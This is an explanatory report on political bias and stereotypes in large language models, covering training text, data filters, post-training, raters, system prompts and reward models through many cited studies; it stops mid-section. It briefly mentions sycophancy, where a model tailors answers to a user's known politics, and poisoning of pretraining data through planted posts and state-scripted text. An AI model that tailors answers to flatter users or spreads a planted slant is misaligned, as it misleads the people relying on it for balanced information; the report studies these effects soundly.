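# Political bias and stereotypes in large language models: where they come from, how they are measured and whether they influence people

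## What counts as bias and as a stereotype in political text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do many search engines, browsers and writing tools. People use them to summarise the news, look up what a party stands for and sometimes decide how to vote. The models learn from human writing and companies then adjust them, so their answers can favour one side of politics or pass on a distorted picture of the people on either side. Both problems are called "political bias", which causes a lot of confusion.

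A chatbot asked what a bus drivers' strike is about and who supports it could take a side by saying that the drivers are "finally standing up" to a management that "claims" it cannot afford a pay rise. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of how models summarise several news articles at once, gives its graders an example of this kind of bias, in which environmental groups "wisely" back the Democrats' plan and only "misguided voices" object. The balanced example gives each party's plan and its cost, and the guidance recommends verbs like "argued" and "stated".

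Or the answer could exaggerate how common a trait is in a group. It might explain that Democrats support the strike because most of them belong to a union, when only 10.5% did in the 2012 survey data that Ahler and Sood used in *The Parties in our Heads* (2017). That answer misdescribes Democrats without praising or attacking anyone.

Or the answer could contain only true sentences but leave something out, such as the company's last offer or the drivers' complaint about faulty brakes. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, call it "informational bias" when the choice of facts sways the reader. But some omissions have nothing to do with politics. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates of the European Parliament. Two small models, Gemma3 and Phi-4, left out many speakers entirely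 because they spoke in the middle of a debate. When the researchers had the models summarise each speech separately before combining the summaries, the results included the missing speakers. A political tilt in Phi-4 became measurable only after this change. The model covered left-of-centre speakers more fully, as did the Claude models in the study. The tilt came mostly from how much of each speech the models kept, and much less from false claims about what the speaker had said.

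### How a model is made, and where bias gets in

Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict each next word in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, they adjust its internal numbers slightly to make the correct words more likely. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is not yet good at answering questions. Bias enters at this stage through what the text says about people and which outlets, countries and decades it comes from. If "homemaker" appears near "woman" more often than near "man", the model learns that association. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) discusses this example.

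Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on example answers, and then people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Political bias can enter through the raters' own politics, the rules they follow, or errors in what the reward model learns from their choices. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, warn that the result may look neutral while carrying the raters' worldview.

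The company's intentions are also relevant, and some companies publish them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training. One is that nobody should be able to identify the model as conservative or liberal from its answers.

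After a model is trained, its developer guides it with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. Anthropic uses its system prompt to ask for balanced information and neutral terms, and reports that the wording can make a substantial difference. A business that builds its own product on Claude can write different instructions and doesn't have to ask for balance.

Features around the model can also introduce bias. When search is on, the product fetches web pages for the model to read before it answers, and the answer can reproduce their slant. Lai and colleagues tested this by giving each model three news articles on the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Eight models released between 2023 and 2025 reproduced between 41% and 66% of each side's slanted facts, depending on the model and the side. It is much less certain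 whether they favoured one side. Four models tested on the full set of questions all repeated slightly more slanted facts from the right than from the centre, but none of those gaps was statistically significant on its own.

AI summaries of politically slanted articles can be more neutral than the articles themselves. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that this was true of 45% of left-leaning articles in right-leaning outlets and 41% of those in centrist outlets.

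Memory, which stores details from a user's earlier conversations, can also introduce bias. A model with a record of how someone votes may tailor its answers to that person, which researchers call sycophancy. Tests do not always cover features such as memory and web search, so a model that scores well may still show bias in a product that includes them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), for example, excludes web search because separate systems choose the sources.

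### Slant, stereotype and partisan stereotype

Political slant is a systematic tilt of a model's answers towards one political side, relative to a stated baseline. A single answer is rarely enough to prove it. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that a person who hates cats has no special bias against them if they dislike all animals equally. Their example is a pair of answers from GPT-5.5, each of which could seem reasonable on its own. When asked to criticise Christianity, the model listed ten harms. When given the same request about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a critique of particular laws, practices and movements.

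Political scientists tend to avoid the phrase "political bias", according to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), because bias in statistics means the distance between an estimate and the truth, and nobody has a true value for political neutrality. They prefer to measure the positions a model expresses, using the positions of real people as the baseline.

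A stereotype is a belief about a group that someone applies to its members. Many stereotypes start from a real difference between groups. Jeoung and colleagues note that about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of people worldwide. Red hair comes to mind because it is at least five times as common among the Irish, even though nine in ten of them don't have it. Psychologists say that such a trait has high representativeness, meaning that it distinguishes the group from others, however common it is within the group. People go wrong when they treat a distinctive trait as a typical one. Where survey data exist, researchers can measure how much a stereotype exaggerates the real difference, using formulas given later in this report. Other stereotypes have no such basis and come from propaganda or misinformation.

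A partisan stereotype is an exaggerated picture of who supports a party, or of what its supporters think. Ahler and Sood asked 1,000 Americans in 2015 to estimate the make-up of both parties:

| Group | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Union members among Democrats | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual people among Democrats | 31.7% | 6.3% |
| People earning over $250,000 a year among Republicans | 38.2% | 2.2% |

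People were least accurate about the party they opposed, but they were also far off about their own. Those who followed political news most closely had the most distorted picture of nearly every group in the survey.

People make the same kind of error about opinions, though not always on both sides. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Republicans rated their own environmental attitudes at 3.73 on a five-point scale, while Democrats guessed 2.16. Democrats rated themselves at 4.15, so the real gap between the parties was about 0.4 points, but Democrats perceived a gap of about 2. Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, which was close and slightly understated the gap.

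Models, too, can exaggerate how strongly a group favors a party. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate American voters in the 2020 election. The simulated men preferred the Republicans by 47.6 points, compared with 2 points among real men.

A model can have a political slant without stereotyping much. Löhr and colleagues gave eight models the Political Compass, an online questionnaire about economic and social views, and scored the answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Llama-3.3 scored −0.917 on the economic questions, and no model scored further left. Its score did not change when the researchers told it to answer as a man, and changed by less than 0.1 when they told it to answer as a woman. Gemini-2.0-flash started slightly nearer the centre, at −0.808, but moved 0.608 to the right when told to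 answer as a white person.

The study counts any movement away from the model's usual answers as a stereotype, without checking it against surveys. Real groups do differ, so some movement could be accurate, and a model whose answers never move could also be wrong. The comparison still shows that political leaning and stereotyping don't always occur together. A model could also stereotype without helping either party, for example by overstating both the share of union members among Democrats and the share of rich people among Republicans.

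### Biased compared with what?

Whether a slanted-looking answer counts as biased depends on the standard it is compared with, and the usual standards disagree. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a language model recommend a party to each member of a sample of German voters. The model recommended the AfD, a far-right party, to 29% of them. A simple calculation recommended it to 20%, by matching voters to the nearest party on the issues they cared about, using political scientists' ratings of party positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Only 15% of the sample reported having voted for the AfD. The model's apparent bias towards the AfD is therefore 9 percentage points when compared with the calculation and 14 when compared with reported votes.

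The model recommends the AfD more often than the population chooses it, by 14 points, and more often than the experts do, by nine. These totals don't show whether the model treats voters equally, which would mean advising those with strict and lenient views on immigration by the same rule and with the same care. On accuracy, the model could even be better than the experts. The study suggests that the model may place the centre-right CDU/CSU nearer the middle on immigration than the experts do, which would push anti-immigration voters towards the AfD. If the model were right about the CDU/CSU, the experts' 20% would be the figure in error. An explanation less favourable to the model is that the AfD attracts so much coverage that it is overrepresented in the training text.

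One argument for judging bias against the population's views is that those views can be measured. Aldahoul and colleagues place 43 models on the same scales as members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and a national sample of voters, so others can check a claim that a model is "left of the median voter". A variant of this approach relies on users' perceptions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, its political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Hall argues that companies could earn broader trust by adjusting to those perceptions. The weakness of using the public's views is that the public can be wrong about facts. For example, Americans believed that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000, and a model that matched public belief would repeat the error.

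Equal treatment is attractive because it doesn't require deciding who is right. Anthropic, which uses this baseline, wants opposing views to get the same depth, engagement and quality of analysis, and argues that a model which makes one side's case better fails to respect the user's independence. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) add in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that reasonable people disagree and that it is hard to know which view is best. But giving a strong case and a weak one equal space can mislead readers about how strong each is. Someone also has to decide which requests mirror each other. Phan and colleagues, for example, pair Islam as a left-coded topic with Christianity as a right-coded one, and a critic could reject that pairing regardless of how the model answers.

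Accuracy seems to be the simplest baseline, and it is enough to settle the union question. People use models to learn what is true, and being fair to both sides does not make a false answer better. But accuracy cannot settle disputes about values, and it does not detect bias in which facts a text includes, since the slanted facts that Lai and colleagues traced may all be correct. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) lists both "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", which will sometimes conflict.

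Expert consensus helps where the evidence is technical or where there is no record to check. Nobody can look up a party's true position on immigration, but a survey of people who study parties is a decent substitute. Expert consensus is useful only as far as the experts agree, and it doesn't settle how to weigh one good against another. If one party rejects what the experts say, a model that follows them will look slanted to that party's supporters. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information may differ between viewpoints, so a model that covers them evenly may have to draw on worse material.

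None of these baselines marks a neutral midpoint. Fisher and colleagues argue that a moderate view is also a political position and that silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces the point to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all be achieved at once. One party could gain from a model's answers even if the model applies the same rule to everyone and its developer intends no advantage for anyone. Fisher and colleagues conclude that neutrality comes in degrees and is still worth approaching. It therefore helps to check which baseline a study uses before interpreting its score.

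### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a model leans politically, whether it stereotypes and whether it influences its readers are separate questions. A questionnaire can help answer the first, and a comparison with survey data can help answer the second, but neither measures the effect on readers. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average when the researchers had told the model to argue for a side. They detected no effect without that instruction.

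Readers may also come to see other people differently, even if their own views on policy don't change. After Ahler and Sood showed partisans the true make-up of the opposing party, the partisans saw its supporters as less extreme. Exaggerated figures from a chatbot might make those supporters seem more extreme, but only an experiment on readers can show whether they do.

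## How training text shapes a model's politics

During pretraining, a model learns to predict how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Suppose 60 of every 100 training sentences beginning "A higher minimum wage will" continue with "help" and 40 with "hurt". The model does best in training if it gives "help" a probability of about 60% and "hurt" about 40%, regardless of which view is right.

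A model's associations between groups and traits, such as "woman" and "homemaker", are probabilities of the same kind. They reflect how often people write about a trait, which can be very different from how many members of the group have it, since newspapers, for example, rarely report that a Democrat doesn't belong to a union.

A program writes an answer by picking words using these probabilities, and its method of picking can turn a modest tendency into a strong one. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely word, as *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding* (2023) explains. In the minimum-wage example, it would write "help" every time, so a 60–40 split in the text would become 100–0 in the answers. A program can instead draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities, which would produce "help" in about 60 answers out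 of 100. Developers can also choose settings between the two.

Training can also exaggerate patterns in the text, a tendency that the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) calls "bias overamplification". Training rewards accurate prediction, so a model can come to rely on any cue that improves its guesses, including accidental correlations. A person's group is often such a cue, because guesses based on it are more accurate than chance even when it is a poor guide to the individual.

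*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) looked for ethnic bias in C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, and in a model trained on it. The researchers asked the model 294,000 questions that each forced a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This 7.5-point gap fell to 4.5 points in C4's New York Times articles and to zero in its Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources matters. The study shows how a forced choice might turn a fairly small difference in text into a consistent preference, though it didn't show that the wording caused the model's bias.

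### How much of the training text is political

Many researchers assumed that models lean left because their training text does, but few had measured how much of that text leans left. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured this for three families of models with public training data: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They picked these families because their pretraining data don't overlap.

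The team drew random samples of 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining dataset and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, and used all of one small post-training dataset. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. If one model chose neutral and the other chose left or right, the team used the left or right label. If one chose left and the other right, they used Gemma's label. The instructions defined the labels in American terms, with left as favouring Democratic or progressive views and right as favouring Republican or conservative ones.

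| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
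| DPO mix | OLMo 3, post-training on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

About 95% of the pretraining text is neutral, and most of that has nothing to do with politics. The post-training data contain about half as much political material, but it is much more one-sided. Left- and right-leaning documents share many topics, such as the federal government and relations with China. Minority rights and affordable housing come up more on the left, and taxes, gun laws and Christianity more on the right. Equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents would be only one possible baseline, and Ceron and colleagues don't argue that developers should aim for it.

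The classifier makes a lot of mistakes. On 2,923 news articles that people had rated, it identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. Its "left" labels were correct 83% of the time and its "right" labels 80%. Because it missed a larger share of the left-leaning articles, Ceron and colleagues suggest they may have undercounted left-leaning text.

This would follow if the web resembled the test articles, but about 61% of those articles were political. The classifier also wrongly labeled 14% of the neutral ones as political. If it did so as often on ordinary web pages, it would have flagged well over 5% of the pretraining text, so its false-alarm rate there must be lower. Nobody has measured how much lower, and even a small rate matters when neutral pages are so common. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 documents are political, and the classifier finds 70% of them and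 wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 2,800 political documents and 1,920 neutral ones, so about two in five of its flags would be wrong. Those errors could raise or lower the ratio.

Two further checks help only a little. The classifier did better on 145 political documents from OLMo's training data, correctly identifying 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. But that set contained no neutral documents, so it can't be used to measure how often the classifier wrongly labels neutral text as left or right. The team also counted articles by news outlet, and between 80% and 86% of the articles they could match to an outlet on their list came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) count as left-leaning, so the choice of outlets could account for most of the imbalance.

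The labelling models could have a political slant themselves. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) found that GPT-4 placed news sites slightly further left than the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check did. If Gemma and Qwen do the same with documents, the left-leaning counts are too high. The classifier seldom confused left with right, so a left-leaning majority is still most likely, but the exact ratios are uncertain.

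### Whether models match their training text

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text's positions on eight policy issues with those the models expressed. To measure the models' positions, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They put each statement to each model in 72 versions and collected 30 answers to each version. A score of 1 means the model always supports a policy, and −1 means it always opposes it.

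GPT-5.4-mini marked whether each document supported or opposed each policy. Each policy's score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. In RefinedWeb, for example, 2,044 documents supported a "liberal society", meaning civil rights, gender equality and protection for minorities, and 641 opposed it. The score is (2,044 − 641) / 2,685, or 0.52.

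The text and model scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly in step. The correlation between OLMo 3's base model and its main pretraining data was already 0.92, and it rose only to 0.96 after training on example answers. This suggests that much of the model's political direction was in place before post-training began.

But each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per issue. The 95% interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the one for Pythia includes zero. Five of the seven comparisons in the average involve versions of OLMo 3, so they are far from independent.

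The wording of the issues also pushes the correlation up. Support is left-wing on four issues, such as expanding social welfare, and right-wing on the other four, such as restricting immigration. A model that was equally left-wing on all eight would have the same positive score on the first four and the same negative score on the others. Going by the published document counts, its correlation with RefinedWeb would be 0.91, higher than the 0.88 of Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. The result therefore mainly shows that the text and the models both lean left. It is much weaker evidence that a model takes its position on each issue from the balance of text on that issue.

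The datasets are also too similar to tell whether a model matches its own more closely than the others. The scores for RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon2 must match the Pile, which it didn't train on, almost as well as it matches RefinedWeb. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown cause. Showing cause takes an experiment that changes the training text and checks whether the model's answers change too.

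### Experiments that change the text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested how further training on political text changes the leanings of RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. Both models are tiny by today's standards. The researchers assembled six collections of similar size, three from news sites and three from Reddit, with one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing collection from each source. They removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful. They then trained a separate copy of each model on each collection and scored the copies on the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10.

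Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and training on right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, RoBERTa's score on social values went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. The team also tried to create an extreme model by using more partisan text and repeating it more often, but the scores stayed well short of either end of the scale.

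The copies of a model differed only in the text they received, so the text caused the differences between them. It is harder to know how large those differences are in political terms because, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, the Political Compass has vague statements and an unclear scoring method. The experiment added text to models that had already finished pretraining, so it doesn't show how much of their original lean came from their pretraining text.

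The added text also affected tasks that don't involve giving a political opinion. Feng and colleagues turned copies of RoBERTa into detectors of hate speech and misinformation. The copy trained on left-wing Reddit text was better at detecting hate speech against Black people, scoring 89.8 compared with 88.0 for the copy trained on right-wing Reddit text. The right-wing copy was better at detecting hate speech against white people, scoring 86.9 compared with 85.1. The copies with left-leaning training were also stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets than from left-leaning ones, and the copies with right-leaning training did the opposite.

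Later experiments used larger models and more specific kinds of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, found that changing what the training text said about AI changed the model's behaviour. The most detailed evidence on politics comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). China's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers print as news. The researchers trained copies of Llama 2, a Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, each on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other web pages.

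Almost 80% of the time, a copy of the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model did. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original answered that it is. A copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy, while a copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

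All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The scripted articles had the largest effect, and their subject matter is unlikely to be the reason because topics and dates were matched. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, even if only slightly. Llama 2 also received these articles at the end of its pretraining, when it had seen very little Chinese. They might have less influence if a developer mixed them into trillions of words from the start. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they can't know how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

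### State media and the mix of languages

State-coordinated text is already in the data that developers use. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public multilingual dataset, for long passages that matched either the scripted articles or articles from a government-approved news app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese text but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing those sites would leave most of the copies.

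Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so researchers tested five models indirectly, by giving them the first ten words of phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web, which suggests that the state-media phrases were in their training data.

A model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question, so the source of that text matters. The additional training on scripted articles had its largest effect in Chinese. Among other languages, the effect was strongest in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese, but it also appeared in English. If one government controls most of the political writing in a language, people who ask in that language may get a different picture of that government from people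 who ask in English.

Waight and colleagues looked for this pattern in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. In countries with little press freedom, GPT and Claude models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference or a slight one in the other direction. The countries differ in many ways besides press freedom, so the comparison alone can't establish the cause, but it is consistent with the Llama experiment. The researchers report the same pattern in the newest models available when they published.

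They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language with few other sources. State media often meet all three conditions, and they can afford to publish for free, while many independent newspapers charge for access. Outsiders can also add text on purpose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that posts in websites' public discussion sections can end up in pretraining data.

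### What filters remove

Before training, developers filter web text to remove spam, abuse and pornography. C4's creators deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that this filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Many of the deleted pages were harmless. In a sample of them, only 31% fell into groups of largely sexual material, and the rest included medical, legal and political texts, some about same-sex marriage.

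These percentages depend on an automatic dialect classifier that isn't very accurate. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked native speakers of African American English to check pages that the same classifier had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% is therefore a rough figure, but the problem isn't limited to one word list. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans.

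Filters can also leave behind a distorted sample of a group's writing. Readers thought that 51% of the C4 pages in which they recognised the dialect were probably not written by native speakers. Some were corporate social media posts, such as one that urged customers to "ball out" by clicking a link. The readers judged that about a quarter of the pages reinforced stereotypes, although they agreed with one another on this no more often than expected by chance. A model trained on little authentic writing from a group has to learn about the group from outsiders, including people who imitate it.

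Filters can remove text about a group as well as text by its members. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, C4's word list flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who aren't transgender. Human readers would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they checked, but there were only two readers, and the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

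Other filters select text for quality instead of screening out bad words. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 favoured pages that resembled Wikipedia and mainstream news. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that the filter gave higher scores to writing from wealthier, more urban and better-educated places, although these traits explained only a small part of the differences in score. Some developers now use an existing language model to rate each document, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). This could carry that model's preferences into the training text of new models.

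Counts by Ceron and colleagues suggest that most of the left-leaning imbalance in training text exists before quality filters run. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they describe as the least curated of the pretraining datasets, have the highest ratios of left- to right-leaning documents, at 2.55 and 2.27. Dolmino3, which went through more filtering than Dolma3, has the lowest, at 1.66. These datasets also draw on different sources, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

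## How developers' choices shape a model's politics

People often say that chatbots inherit their programmers' bias. Programmers seldom write political opinions into a model, but they and their colleagues make choices that affect its answers, sometimes in ways that nobody intended. Five of these choices matter most for politics:

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What it changes | Evidence on politics |
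|---|---|---|---|
| Which text to train on | Research and data teams | What the base model associates with groups, parties and policies | Experiments that change the text |
| What the written rules say | Policy staff and managers | Which answers count as good | Published rules, but few tests of their effect |
| Who rates the answers | The company or a contractor | Which answer wins when the rules leave room for judgement | Very little |
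| How to train the reward model | Engineers | Which answers later training makes more likely | Controlled training runs |
| What the system prompt says | Product teams and business customers | Answers from the next conversation onwards, without retraining | The same questions asked under different prompts |

Feng et al. and Waight et al. showed by experiment that the choice of training text affects a model's politics. But a company can choose text for its quality or cost and still end up with a slanted model, so the slant doesn't prove that the developer wanted it.

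### Do models take after their makers?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) provides some of the broadest evidence for the claim in its title. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, with requests as plain as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate the writer's apparent opinion of the person on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

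American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and environmentalism, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

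The study can't show whether the companies intended any of this. A Chinese model might describe a Hong Kong activist coldly because its developer trained it to, because its raters preferred cold descriptions, or because it picked up the tone from the scripted newspaper articles that Waight and colleagues found in Chinese web data. The description would be the same in each case. Buyl and colleagues argue that the pattern depends on the developer's region as well as the language, and they point to design choices. But those choices include which text to train on, so the argument doesn't distinguish intention from the effects of the data. They say they did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little.

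Another weakness of the method is that each model graded its own descriptions, and some models are stricter than others. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), four models graded the same encyclopedia articles. Claude rated 25% of them neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. Some of the differences Buyl and colleagues found could therefore come from the grading. Dolan reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that Tijl De Bie, who worked on both studies, also thinks the effects may be fairly small in isolation.

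### Before and after post-training

A base model and the chatbot made from it share the same pretraining text, so comparing them can show what post-training adds. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven such pairs of small models from American, French and Chinese developers. They wrote short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They ran each test with the countries in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first answer. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably, and kept only the scenarios in which the preference usually reversed as it should.

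The clearest result came from Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The base model showed no significant preference for or against China, but the chatbot favoured China at average odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, the chatbot had moved from the base model in the direction that Bladon and Bent expected from the developer's home country, with all three Western models moving away from China and three of the four Chinese models moving towards it.

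The general pattern is weaker than the Qwen result. Seven coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven one time in eight. Two of the comparisons are also doubtful. The base version of Mistral, a French model, gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, and the base version of GLM 4 behaved as if it had already gone through some post-training. Without those two, four of the remaining five models moved in the expected direction. Qwen was the only chatbot that clearly favoured China. Mistral's chatbot favoured France when the researchers asked in French but disfavoured it when they asked in English, so it doesn't look as if the company set out to make the model favour France.

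Even Qwen's preference depended on how the question was asked. When it had to explain its reasoning before answering, it chose China about half the time, although the probabilities behind its choices still favoured China.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ceron and colleagues, who found that OLMo 3's policy positions already resembled its training text before post-training. Both could be right, since opinions on welfare and immigration may form at a different stage from preferences between countries. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the base models may already have had preferences about countries that a multiple-choice test didn't bring out, so the title of their paper overstates their evidence. They also can't tell a deliberate political aim from a side effect of training a model to be helpful or to avoid harm.

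### Written rules and the people who apply them

Companies write rules for what a good answer looks like, and raters and models learn from them. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not share its opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic adds that this does not justify false balance. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which it revises often, OpenAI told models to take an objective point of view by default and not to steer users towards an agenda.

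xAI's instructions for Grok 4 in July 2025 also asked for balance. For contentious topics, they told the model to find a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. But they also warned that subjective media sources may be biased, and allowed "politically incorrect statements" if the model could support them well. A model that follows this warning may trust newspapers less than one that follows the other companies' rules, even though all three companies ask for balance.

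A company's published rules describe its stated aims but are poor evidence of what its model does, because raters have to interpret the rules and training may not teach them fully. Outsiders also can't rerun a company's training with one rule changed, so they can't measure how much any single rule affects the model.

Raters' own politics have the most influence when two answers both satisfy the rules, so it matters whom the company chooses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI described hiring about 40 contractors, partly for how often their judgements matched those of its own researchers. Choosing raters this way makes the ratings more consistent, but it can also pass the researchers' views on to the model. Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey, and the published results cover their age, gender, ethnicity, nationality and education,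 but not their politics.

In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), the best-known experiment on programmers themselves, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers each build a program to predict how well people would do in mathematics. They randomly varied the engineers' training data, their incentives and what they were told about bias. Most of the bias in the predictions came from biased data. Women, members of minorities and engineers who scored low on a test of unconscious gender bias did not write less biased programs than the others.

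This is some evidence against the idea that programmers pass their own prejudices straight into their code, but it is very thin evidence about political bias in chatbots. The engineers were predicting mathematics scores, not post-training a language model, and the study looked at their demographics and gender bias rather than their politics. People are mostly guessing when they claim that a chatbot leans left because its programmers or raters do.

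### What reward models prefer

More is known about reward models, because researchers can train their own and read off the scores. During training, engineers usually adjust the model until the difference between two answers' scores predicts which one people chose:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, a reward model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a reward model that consistently gives one political side slightly higher scores will push the chatbot towards that side.

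Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models score left-leaning and right-leaning statements differently. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one from each side, on the same topic and as similar as possible in style and length. A pair on the minimum wage, for example, would have one statement in favor of raising it and one in favor of leaving it alone. The researchers then compared the average scores for each side.

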